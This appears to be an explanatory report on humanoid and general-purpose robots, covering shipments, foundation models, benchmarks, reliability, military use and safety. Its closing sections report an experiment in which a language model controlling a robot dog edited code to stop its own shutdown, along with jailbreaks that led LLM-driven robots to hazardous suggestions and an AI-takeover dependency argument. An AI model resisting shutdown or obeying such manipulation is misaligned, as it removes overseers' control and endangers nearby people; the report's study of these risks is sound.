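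Boston Dynamics' less human-looking machines do far more work than its humanoids. Stretch, an arm on a wheeled base, unloads boxes from lorries. The logistics company DHL says Stretch can unload up to 700 boxes an hour, and in 2025 it agreed to add 1,000 more Boston Dynamics robots. Stretch can't do much except move boxes, so it isn't a general-purpose robot, but a humanoid sold for warehouse work has to compete with machines like it as well as with people.

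### How many humanoids have companies shipped?

Chinese companies make nearly all the humanoids that reach customers. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that more than 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000.

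This is probably the best count available, but others differ a great deal.

| Period | Who counted | Humanoids shipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | about 13,000 |
| 2025 | IDC | about 18,000 |
| January–June 2026 | Count reported by TechNode | about 19,100 |
| January–June 2026 | Counterpoint | over 22,000 |
| January–June 2026 | Chinese industry group, China only | over 40,000 |
| January–September 2026 | Counterpoint | over 38,000 |

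The two figures for 2025 come from separate CGTN reports (2026), one on IDC's count and one on Omdia's. Omdia's total follows from its estimate that the Chinese company AgiBot shipped over 5,100 robots and had 39% of the market. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) has the lowest count for early 2026, and World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026) has the highest.

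Estimates differ even for single companies. Omdia estimates that Unitree, another large Chinese maker, shipped 4,200 humanoids in 2025, but Unitree itself claims more than 5,500. This is probably partly because they count different things. Some counts may leave out small robots or those with wheels instead of legs, and a robot that a maker sends to its own training centre may or may not count as a shipment. If the Chinese industry group's definition is reasonable, the nine-month total could be nearer 70,000.

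Counterpoint's shipment figures may also leave out robots that a company keeps for its own use. AgiBot led the third quarter with 28.8% of Counterpoint's total, or roughly 350 robots a week. Tesla's output in August, as reported by The Information, was about as high. Even one month at 300 a week would have put Tesla above Booster Robotics, which ranked fourth with 5.3% of the quarter's shipments. Tesla isn't in Counterpoint's top five, so either Counterpoint excludes robots for internal use or The Information's figure is too high.

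The average humanoid is cheaper and smaller than those in factory videos. IDC estimated 2025 revenue from humanoids at about $440 million, or some $24,000 per robot. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 robots it counted for AgiBot were full-size. Unitree's best-selling model, the G1, is about 1.3 metres tall and can lift only two or three kilograms with one arm, so it would be of little use for loading car parts.

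### Shows, laboratories and factories

Shipments are a poor measure of work done because most buyers don't want the robot to do a worker's job, as Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 shows. The robot counts below are its percentages applied to a total of 22,000.

| Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research, education and collecting training data | over 60% | over 13,000 |
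| Guiding and serving visitors | about 19% | about 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | about 2,900 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | about 1,100 |

About 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* lists Unitree's G1 and AgiBot's small X series as the most common robots for shows and research. A G1 may be excellent value for a university or for a company that hires it out to dance, but those purchases are not evidence that it can do physical work for a whole shift.

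TechNode's source puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments in the same six months, while Counterpoint's shares for service, manufacturing and logistics add up to only 37%. "Commercial" may include paid performances, which would explain much of the gap. Counterpoint's narrower categories show more clearly what the robots do.

In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that deal with the public. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of the year. UBTech, based in Shenzhen, shipped about 1,000 robots in the first half of the year and about 3,200 in the third quarter, raising its share of shipments from about 4% to almost 20%. Part of this rise came from a new lifelike series for reception desks, exhibitions and guided tours. These robots have to talk, gesture and perhaps walk, but they may never need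 to pick anything up.

Galbot's robots handle goods in Chinese pharmacies, which is closer to ordinary work. The company's project with the delivery firm Meituan has moved from a trial to daily operation. According to ITHome's summary of the Counterpoint research, shops are a demanding place to start because the stock keeps changing and round-the-clock opening exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. The robots are in use in the field, and that use may be becoming routine. Galbot shipped about 800 robots of all kinds in the third quarter, but there are no published figures for how many orders its pharmacy robots get wrong or how often staff have to help.

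In factories, AgiBot's larger G series loads and unloads machines and does some assembly for the electronics maker Longcheer and the car-parts supplier Joyson. UBTech has raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S, its factory model, to 5,000. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi says manufacturing and warehouse projects are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) calls them mainly experimental. Qi expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027. Shipment figures count robots bought for trials as well as those bought for regular work.

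UBTech has given one of the few direct comparisons between the productivity of robots and people. Its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the latest Walker S was 30–50% as productive as a human worker, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. The true figure is unlikely to be much higher, since UBTech sells the robot and has an incentive to overstate its productivity. The company hoped to reach 80% by 2027.

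A slow robot can still be worth buying. If it works at 40% of a person's pace for 20 hours a day, it does as much as a person in an eight-hour shift. The calculation fails if the robot breaks down often or someone has to stand next to it, so the missing intervention figures from BMW matter more than the cycle time.

### A housekeeper with a headset

People can also help robots remotely. For example, NEO, a home humanoid from the company 1X, is meant to do some chores by itself. For those it hasn't learned, the owner can book a time when a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and controls it. 1X began taking orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised the first American deliveries for 2026.

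In the Wall Street Journal's *I Tried the First Humanoid Home Robot. It Got Weird* (2025), Joanna Stern describes trying a humanoid home robot before its launch. A person controlled the robot in every chore she saw. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge about three metres away, and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Most people could load those items in 15 or 20 seconds. Because a person was already making the robot's decisions, better AI alone would not make it as fast as a human.

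The test took place over a year ago, and the robot and its software have probably improved since. 1X's sales are likely to be modest so far. The company was not among Counterpoint's top five by shipments in the third quarter. Galbot, the smallest of the five, had 5% of shipments, so 1X shipped fewer than about 800 robots in those three months if Counterpoint counted them.

Remote operation is also common at demonstrations, where it is easy to overlook. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests, with considerable help from people out of sight. Such demonstrations can still provide evidence about hardware. If an operator can make a robot fold a shirt, its hands are good enough for the task, but this doesn't show whether its software could do it without the operator.

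Robots in training centres may work all day and produce only data. Operators remotely guide them through the same movements again and again, and developers use the recordings to train the software that will control later robots. The Chinese company Leju, which shipped 650 humanoids in the first half of 2026, has placed robots in several such centres.

A customer who wants to save labour needs to know how many robots one operator can look after. If each robot needs its own operator, the customer saves nothing except perhaps the operator's journey to work or the difference in wages between two countries. If each robot needed help 10% of the time, one person could in theory cover ten, but requests would often overlap and some robots would have to wait. Even with five robots, two or more would need help at once about 8% of the time. None of the companies described here has published the figures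 a buyer would need to work out how many of its robots one operator could cover.

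## What limits what a general-purpose robot can do?

How often a robot needs help depends on its software, its hands and how long it runs before something breaks. The software has improved the most. Engineers used to program each task separately, but many companies now train robot foundation models, large neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements for many tasks.

### From a picture to a movement

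The American company Physical Intelligence introduced its model π0.7 in April 2026 and has published the design. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly these steps for a robot told to clean a kitchen.

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply current images and a few from the previous seconds. The robot also reports the position of each joint.
2. A planning network breaks the job into short instructions, such as "open the fridge door".
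3. A vision-language network with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) combines the images and the instruction into an internal representation of the scene. It has already learned from web images and text what fridges look like.
4. A smaller network, the "action expert", uses this representation to produce the next 50 movement commands at once. On most of the company's robots they cover one second.
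5. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these commands, and the model then replaces the rest with new ones based on newer images.
6. Simple controllers drive the motors to the commanded positions.

Another network can supplement an instruction with a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The picture can show how to grip the handle, which "open the fridge door" leaves out. Generating a picture takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre processors, so the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

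π0.7 controls arms that are fixed in place or ride on a wheeled base, so balance is not much of a problem. A walking humanoid needs a faster layer as well. In Figure's Helix 02 software, announced in January 2026, a small network adjusts the joints 1,000 times a second to keep the robot upright, while slower networks work out what to do with its hands.

### Copying people and practising alone

Developers mostly use demonstrations to teach robots to handle objects. A person steers the robot through a task, and a model learns to produce similar movements from similar images. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that learned from more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. Fifty people working full time would need about a year to record that much.

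Perfect demonstrations teach a robot little about recovering from mistakes, so Physical Intelligence also trains its π0.7 model on failed attempts, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. When the robot is working, its instructions always specify the highest quality and no mistakes. In a laundry experiment, adding poorer recordings could make a model trained without the labels worse, but the model trained with them kept improving.

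Robots can also learn by trial and error, which researchers call reinforcement learning. Training strengthens the movements that lead to success. Physical Intelligence used this method to train separate models for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. A single model, π0.7, then learned from recordings of those models and roughly matched their performance.

Walking and acrobatics matured before handling objects, so a humanoid that can do a backflip may be unable to empty a dishwasher. A large part of the reason is that movement is easier to learn in simulation. Trial and error is slow on a real robot, but a simulator can run thousands of copies at once, and a simulated fall breaks nothing. To teach walking, the simulator mainly has to model the robot's body and the ground, and it's easy to detect a fall. Folding a shirt is much harder to simulate because the fabric bends and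 slides in so many ways, and a program also has to judge whether the result counts as folded. Homes also contain far more kinds of objects than kinds of floor.

### New rooms, new tasks and new robots

The best recent evidence comes from developers' own tests and from public benchmarks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's current model in July, and Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* relays the success rates from the company's charts. The Table30 benchmark tests models on 30 tasks with real robots, and the BEHAVIOR Challenge, run from Stanford University, uses 100 household tasks in simulated homes. In the table, the Table30 results come from the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), and the BEHAVIOR results are for the 2026 runner-up, which *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*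 (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes.

| Model and test | What was new to the model | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, familiar tasks | Little | Not given | Often over 90% |
| π0.7, unfamiliar tasks | The task, or the robot doing it | Not given | 60–80% |
| Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid picking up objects | Not stated | Not given | 46–76% |
| Qwen-RobotManip, Table30 | The test runs, not the tasks | Not given | 45% |
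| BEHAVIOR runner-up, simulated homes | The test set-ups, not the tasks | 2,000 | 41% |

These percentages don't rank the models, because the tasks differ so much. Picking up a cup is one action, whereas a BEHAVIOR task took the human demonstrators almost six minutes on average.

π0.7 has the strongest evidence of coping with unfamiliar surroundings. Its developers tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, using 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each. It followed far more of the instructions than the company's earlier models did. That is a useful range of rooms, though still only six of them.

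In another test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its folding data came from other robots. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who also had experience of folding only with a different robot, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. They made 30 attempts, but no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so one of those figures must be slightly off. If the model also had about 30 attempts, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 63% to 90%. The operators would presumably have improved with practice, but the model's result is still impressive.

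Developers of such models can't always tell whether a skill is new. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot did part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the company could then train the planning network on those spoken instructions. A long search of the training data turned up two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related material from another laboratory. The model had to combine these fragments with what it had learned elsewhere, so it did more than copy a skill but didn't invent one from scratch.

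Table30 tests different models on the same real-world tasks, so its results are a useful check on developers' claims. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* gives a success rate of 45% for Qwen's model and 37% for the runner-up. Both were tested as "generalists", meaning that one model handles all the tasks for a given type of robot. In its first tests of generalists, *RoboChallenge* (2025) trained them on about 50 demonstrations of each task. A 45% success rate after that sort of preparation suggests that a buyer couldn't yet leave such a robot to do varied work unsupervised.

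### Two thousand attempts at housework

BEHAVIOR has the clearest count of trials. Teams get 200 human demonstrations of each task, and a wheeled robot with two simple grippers must finish within 1.5 times the average human time. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules require the organisers to rerun the best entries on hidden versions of the tasks and bar teams from submitting the best of several attempts. The runner-up fully completed the task in 41.2% of attempts, or about 824 of 2,000.

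Each attempt also receives a score equal to the share of the task's goals that the robot achieved. The runner-up averaged 0.615. Subtracting its successful attempts leaves an average of about a third for the failed ones. Partial completion may be useful when the task is tidying toys, but leaving a meal half-finished with the stove on is worse than not cooking at all.

Progress has been fast. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the 2025 winner fully completed 12.4% of the hidden tests. This isn't directly comparable with the 2026 results, because that year's challenge had twice as many tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. The team behind it won in 2025 with an average score of 0.260, and its new model scored 0.371 on the same 50 tasks, mostly because of longer training. The team's full 2026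 entry, which handed some of the 100 tasks to a language model, came only ninth.

General-purpose language models have also become useful for controlling robots. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, control the simulated robot on 14 tasks through tools for looking and moving. It scored 0.639, against 0.108 for their own robot model. The team had picked tasks on which Astra did better in trials, so the gap would be smaller on a fair sample. But Astra also did well on the full set of 100 tasks. He and colleagues describe another team's system that used Astra and completed 37% of them, with one attempt at each.

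It was very slow, however, averaging more than 400 minutes per task, including preparation. Under the challenge's rules, the simulator can pause for up to ten minutes while the model generates each command, but a real robot would have to react immediately if a glass started to slip. Faster language models would help, but for now this approach is better suited to planning a robot's actions than to reacting quickly.

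### Why long tasks fail

A robot that rarely fails at any single step can still fail often at a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a robot completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To complete the 100-step task 90% of the time, it could fail only about once in 950 steps.

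The robot can do much better if it notices its mistakes. Suppose it detects a share d of its failures and tries each of those steps once more, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p)dp.

| Success at first try | Failures noticed and retried | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 36% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 48% |
| 99% | None | 82% | 37% |
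| 99% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.9% | None | 98% | 90% |

By this calculation, noticing 90% of its failures helps the 99% reliable robot about as much as making 90% fewer mistakes. A less skilful robot that checks its work can also outperform a more skilful one that doesn't.

Retrying works only if the failure is reversible and its cause goes away. A robot that misses a cup can reach again, but one that drops the cup may break it. If the cup is transparent and the camera can't detect its edge, the second attempt will probably fail like the first.

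A robot can also complete one skill and still leave things in the wrong state for the next, according to research cited by He and colleagues. For example, it might put a pan on the table as instructed but leave the handle out of reach. The current image also may not show which step comes next, since a closed fridge looks the same before and after the robot has put the milk away. He and colleagues' model received images covering only two seconds, and a separate network had to estimate how far the task had progressed.

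The BEHAVIOR results give a rough idea of current reliability. Larchenko and colleagues divided the 100 household tasks into 413 stages, or about four per task. If all stages were equally hard, the runner-up's 41% would correspond to about 81% success per stage, including any corrections, but the tasks actually vary a lot. Another team's system, described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once but succeeded in only 454 of 1,000 attempts on the public version of the test.

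Developers are working on ways for robots to detect failed steps. Parada describes a planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that tracks progress through tasks lasting several minutes and corrects steps that fail. In commercial use, people still do some of this work. One company that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models reported that a newer version caused "less fatigue for our remote intervention team".

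### Hands, batteries and falls

Better software can't fully make up for poor hands. Google DeepMind tested a humanoid with five-fingered hands, each capable of 22 separately controllable movements. According to Humanoid Guide, the hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. They tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts, sealed a ziplock bag in 40% and used a dustpan in 32%. Simple two-fingered grippers on a different robot had a 90% success rate on precise insertion tasks. The tasks differed, so this doesn't prove that grippers are better, but a factory with a choice would have good reason to start with them.

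Screwing a bulb in is probably harder because the thread has to line up, and people do this largely by touch. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. π0.7 receives only images and joint positions, so it has to infer from these whether its grip is slipping, often while the gripper blocks the camera's view. Figure says the touch sensors in Figure 03's fingertips can detect a force equal to the weight of three grams. But most recordings of people doing chores contain no touch data, so developers have much less to train on.

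Batteries are a smaller problem in a factory than in the field. Figure advertises about five hours of battery life for Figure 03, and Boston Dynamics advertises about four for Atlas, which can change its own battery. Hard use drains batteries faster. In April 2025, the robot Tiangong Ultra won a humanoid half-marathon in Beijing in two hours and 40 minutes. It needed three battery changes, an average of about 40 minutes per battery. It also fell once, and only six of the 21 robots that started reached the finish. Humanoids run much better now, but they still need someone to bring them power when they work away from a charger.

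There is less evidence about wear. Figure's robots at BMW ran for only 1,250 hours in total. A single robot working two eight-hour shifts a day would run for 4,000 hours in a year of 250 working days. A manufacturer that wants to sell robots for such work needs to show that one can last several years at that rate, and none of the results described here comes close to showing this.

Falls can cause damage and hurt people. At a trade fair in 2023, Agility's humanoid Digit succeeded at 99% of its tasks over about 20 hours of demonstrations but fell a couple of times, or about once every ten hours. Digit has had three years of development since, but any two-legged robot uses power to stay upright, so cutting the power in an emergency can make it collapse. Wheeled robots avoid most of this problem, but they are worse at handling stairs and rough ground.

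### 270 million miles without a driver

Driverless cars show how dependable a robot can become at one job. Waymo, a sister company of Google, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. Its own analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune reported in November that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The sample is large enough that luck can't explain a difference of this size, but the result depends on the comparison drivers, which Waymo chose. There is much less evidence on deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so even human drivers would have only about three in 270 million miles.

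Waymo's cars can still fail in unusual situations. In November 2026, several drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Such mistakes appear in injury statistics only if someone is hurt. Machines running the same software also tend to make similar mistakes, as several cars did here.

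Some of Waymo's methods would work for general-purpose robots. The company started in limited areas and gradually added more, and a factory can similarly start a robot on one task behind a fence. Waymo's cars can request advice from a remote employee while still steering themselves. In early 2026 Waymo said that about 70 remote employees were on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. A car can usually stop when its software can't determine what to do, and so can a robot on wheels. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model halted a humanoid when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear.

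Other parts of Waymo's success are harder to copy. A car's main task is to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to touch hundreds of different objects with the right force. A car also has only a few controls, and the rules and signs it follows are fairly standard. Waymo also has far more experience to learn from. Its cars have driven 270 million miles, which even at an average of 30 miles an hour is 9 million hours, about 7,200 times as long as Figure's robots worked at BMW.

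Waymo could compare its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers because police and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades. Nobody keeps records of how often people break plates or leave the stove on, so a company that wanted to show that its robot was safer than a person at housework would first have to measure how often people make these mistakes.

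## Could general-purpose robots be armed, hijacked or act against people?

All three have happened in some form. Armies have put guns on four-legged robots, hackers have taken over robot vacuum cleaners, and in a test, an AI model stopped people from switching off a robot it controlled. None of this is confirmed to have killed anyone.

### Robot dogs with guns

Armed forces have gone furthest with four-legged robots, or robot dogs. The same robot can carry a camera, a gas sensor or a rifle, and can climb stairs that would stop most wheeled machines. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back in a joint exercise with Cambodia. Larger "robot wolves" joined an exercise of China's 76th Group Army in July 2025, the first public manoeuvre for this type of machine, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui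 dirige des chiens-robots* (2026). American forces tested a robot dog with a gun turret in Saudi Arabia in 2024, mainly as a defence against drones. They are also testing robot dogs for reconnaissance, Semafor reports.

These exercises show that a robot dog can carry a gun, but the armies have published no hit rates. A person usually steers the robot and aims through its camera. An armed robot dog therefore needs a dedicated operator, just as an FPV drone does, and it moves much more slowly than the drone.

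### A pledge by six companies

In October 2022, six robot makers promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or help others do so. The six were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). Robert Playter, then Boston Dynamics' chief executive, was worried about individuals arming robots they had bought.

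There is no public evidence that any of the six companies has sold an armed robot since the pledge, but the pledge has done little to keep weapons off robots. ZME Science points out that the companies said they would try to stop customers from adding weapons but didn't explain how. They also did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

A robot maker can refuse to supply a gun mount, but it can't do much about a customer who buys an ordinary robot and bolts one on. The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* mentions that the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower from Throwflame, is built on Unitree's Go2. The robot dog in the 2024 Chinese exercise also looked like a Unitree model, though Unitree said it did not sell to the army.

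Other companies did not sign the pledge. One is Ghost Robotics, an American firm that sells robot dogs to the United States and its allies and does not restrict how they use them. Arms makers have fitted guns to its robots. Within two months of the pledge, a Chinese company had shown a robot dog that carried a machine gun and could be dropped off by a drone, according to Michigan Tech (2022). Of the companies that now ship the most humanoids, only Unitree was among the six signatories.

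### Two humanoids in Ukraine

Foundation Future Industries, a Californian start-up, openly builds humanoids for war. Its Phantom MK-1 is about 1.75 metres tall and weighs about 80 kg, according to OODA Loop's *AI-powered soldiers*. Digi24's *Ucraina testează un robot care să fie trimis pe front* reports that co-founder Mike LeBlanc wanted the robot to be able to use any weapon a person can.

The robots' work in Ukraine was more modest. Foundation sent two of them in February 2026, and they mainly did logistics work in dangerous areas, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said the trial proved that they could pick up supplies. But they could carry only 20 kg, were not waterproof and lacked the battery life for sustained use, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump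 as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. The trial also showed that they needed stronger joints and a way to get up after a fall, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2*.

Headlines about robot soldiers in Ukraine describe a trial of two robots that carried loads. There are no published figures for how many trips they made or how often they failed, and most of the information about the trial comes from the manufacturer. On the five-step scale of evidence, the trial is closer to a manufacturer's demonstration than to use in the field, even though it took place in a country at war.

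Foundation says its next model, the MK2, can carry 91 kg and withstand rain and dust. Initial production is due to start in early 2027, and the company does not rule out armed versions if the American military asks for them. It says a person will make the final decision on using force, but Pathak has said the robots will have to decide by themselves in some situations where time is short, which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

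It is unclear whether Foundation will get that far. Pathak has talked of building up to 50,000 robots by the end of 2027, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots For War And Work*. That is nearly as many humanoids as the whole industry is on course to ship in 2026. But the company failed to pay its staff on 30 October. The $24 million in Pentagon contracts that many articles mention belonged to a firm Foundation had acquired, according to UA.News' *Foundation failed to pay salaries, CEO borrowed $4.6 million from company*. Pathak then fired LeBlanc, who sued for wrongful dismissal on 3 December, according to Violante's (2026) *Foundation Future Industries, stipendi saltati e CEO sotto accusa*.

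China's state arms maker Norinco has better finances but has shown even less. On 3 December 2026, Chinese television showed Norinco's humanoid crawling under obstacles, placing a dummy explosive charge and waving three robot wolves forward. The machines have a radio network, so the wave was probably for the audience. The humanoid also copied the movements of a journalist in a motion-capture suit. Norinco's spokesman said the robot could patrol autonomously, but the military commentator Song Zhongping said it still needed an operator to get around obstacles, according to Channel 24's *Повзає та повторює рухи людини* (2026).

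Armies are still interested in humanoid robots. The US Army picked five winners in a humanoid competition after field evaluations in September 2026 (Militarnyi, *U.S. Army Selects Five Winners in Humanoid Robot Competition*, 2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, the former Ukrainian defence minister, wants "humanoid-like" robots on the battlefield by the end of March 2027 (Livingstone, *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots*, 2026). These are plans and tests, and no published account shows a humanoid fighting.

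### Why a cheap drone is the better weapon

Pathak has suggested leasing a Phantom for about $100,000 a year. The same money would buy 34 small drones at the price the Pentagon expects to pay, about $2,900 each. It would have bought Russia more than 300 of the first Molniyas.

A humanoid is also slow. At a walking pace of 5 km/h, it would take four hours to cross the 20 km danger zone near the Ukrainian front, and its battery might be flat by then. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the same distance in 12 minutes. The humanoid is as easy to hit as a person, depends on about 20 motors that all have to work, and may not get up if it falls under fire.

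Wheeled and tracked robots are also better than humanoids at carrying loads. Those Ukraine uses cost between $1,000 and $64,000, according to UNIAN, and some carry up to 200 kg, ten times as much as the Phantom MK-1. One Ukrainian platoon commander said that losing three or four in a week was already a noticeable cost. Few armies would accept such losses of a machine that costs $100,000 a year. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Next Web, argues that Ukraine has shown the need to build quickly and cheaply, which is the opposite of making robots look human.

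Legs and hands would help most inside buildings. Bondar points out that stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors are designed for human movement. A small drone can fly through a broken window, but it can't open a door or search a cupboard. The US Marine Corps planned to train Phantom to put explosives on doors so that troops could enter more safely. Handling chemicals and unexploded bombs would also be sensible jobs for robots, since speed matters little there and a person would otherwise be at risk.

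A humanoid might be even more useful well behind the front, where people fit warheads to drones, change batteries and repair ground robots. If it could do these jobs, each drone would need a smaller crew, which would add more to an army's firepower than giving the robot a rifle. But the work is delicate, and Google DeepMind's five-fingered humanoid usually failed even to install a light bulb, so it would have to improve a great deal before anyone let it handle a warhead.

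### Taking over somebody else's robot

An outsider could take control of someone else's robots. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. It could give a nearby attacker full control of a robot. More worryingly, an infected robot could pass the attack on to others within wireless range, so one break-in could affect a whole warehouse. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had fixed most of the problems.

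Hackers have already taken over simpler robots in people's homes. In 2024, they made robot vacuum cleaners from the Chinese company Ecovacs shout insults at their owners in several American cities, and made one chase a dog. Vacuum cleaners can't do much physical harm, but a humanoid with the same security weakness could hit someone or turn on a stove.

People can also talk robots run by language models into unsafe behaviour. University of Pennsylvania researchers used three robotic systems, including the Go2, to test an algorithm designed to bypass such models' safety rules. In Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher describes tests in which robots rejected openly malicious commands but could still be manipulated into hazardous behaviour. In one trial, a robot dog identified crowds as the best places for explosives. A robot's instructions will often come from its owner,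 so these results are evidence of how easily owners could misuse robots as well as of how strangers could hijack them.

There is no public record of a hijacked humanoid or robot dog injuring anyone. That is only mildly reassuring, because few of these robots work near the public and attackers have so far had little to gain from hijacking them.

### Accidents and complaints

Malfunctions are a more immediate danger than hacking. In 2025, a Unitree H1 hanging from a frame thrashed its arms and legs while people stood nearby. Its owner, the robot-fighting company REK, said the robot's software had been trying to control its whole body while its feet were off the ground.

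The most serious complaint concerns Figure, whose robots worked at BMW. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025, claiming that it had fired him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, but not that a robot had injured anyone. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

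Nobody publishes a full count of injuries from humanoids, and the robots have not worked near people long enough to show that they are safe. American employers record roughly 2.4 injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers, who together work about 200,000 hours. At that rate, the expected number of injuries in the 1,250 hours that Figure's robots ran at BMW is only 0.015. A humanoid could be many times more dangerous than a human colleague and still complete such a trial without hurting anybody.

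Industrial robots have a longer record. Larry Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) found 41 deaths. Most involved stationary robots, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. Factories usually fence off such machines, but a household robot has to work near people.

### The robot dog that stayed on

A more unusual danger is that the AI controlling a robot resists its operators. Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a test in which researchers gave a language model control of a real robot dog and told it to patrol a room. The model received pictures from the dog's camera and sent movement commands. The room contained a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", which would switch off the robot at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes prevented the shutdown, for example by changing the relevant code.

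The model resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. The two results are compatible, because 3 out of 10 is consistent with any true rate between about 7% and 65%. Explicitly telling the model to allow the shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

The robot dog never threatened anyone. It kept patrolling because the model could edit the software that handled the stop button. A switch that cuts power to the motors without going through that software would have stopped it, although a two-legged robot that loses power might fall on somebody.

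Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown. After Palisade reported similar behaviour in software-only tests, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained it better than a drive for self-preservation, according to BlueDot Impact. If a model is told to finish a task and also told that it may be switched off, it might be unclear which instruction takes priority. But Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time even when explicitly told not to.

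*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replies that most of the resistance came from one of the 13 models tested, Grok 4, and that the results for the other 12 could count as evidence against a widespread problem. This is a fair criticism of sweeping claims about AI, but a robot running that one model could still endanger someone nearby. It would make little difference to that person whether the model was trying to preserve itself or had misunderstood its orders.

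AI models have also exceeded their instructions in cases that didn't involve robots. In 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta confirmed that their models had entered real companies' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic reviewed four of these cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* but found no attempt at concealment.

### Would a hostile AI need robots?

AI systems run on computers that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people supply. If an AI system killed these people, the power stations would eventually fail and the AI would stop running. By this argument, a hostile AI would have to wait until robots could replace the workers it depends on, which would give people time to notice the danger.

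Today's robots are a long way from that, because people still do most of the work of keeping them going.

| Job | Who does it now |
|---|---|
| Charging | Some robots, such as Atlas and UBTech's Walker S2, can change their own batteries, but people run the power grid |
| Repair | People, such as the 10 to 12 in the workshop of a Ukrainian drone battalion |
| Rescue after a breakdown | People, sometimes with another robot |
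| Making parts | Industrial robots and other machines, with people to set them up and maintain them |
| Final assembly | Mostly people |
| Making chips | Highly automated factories that still need large staffs |

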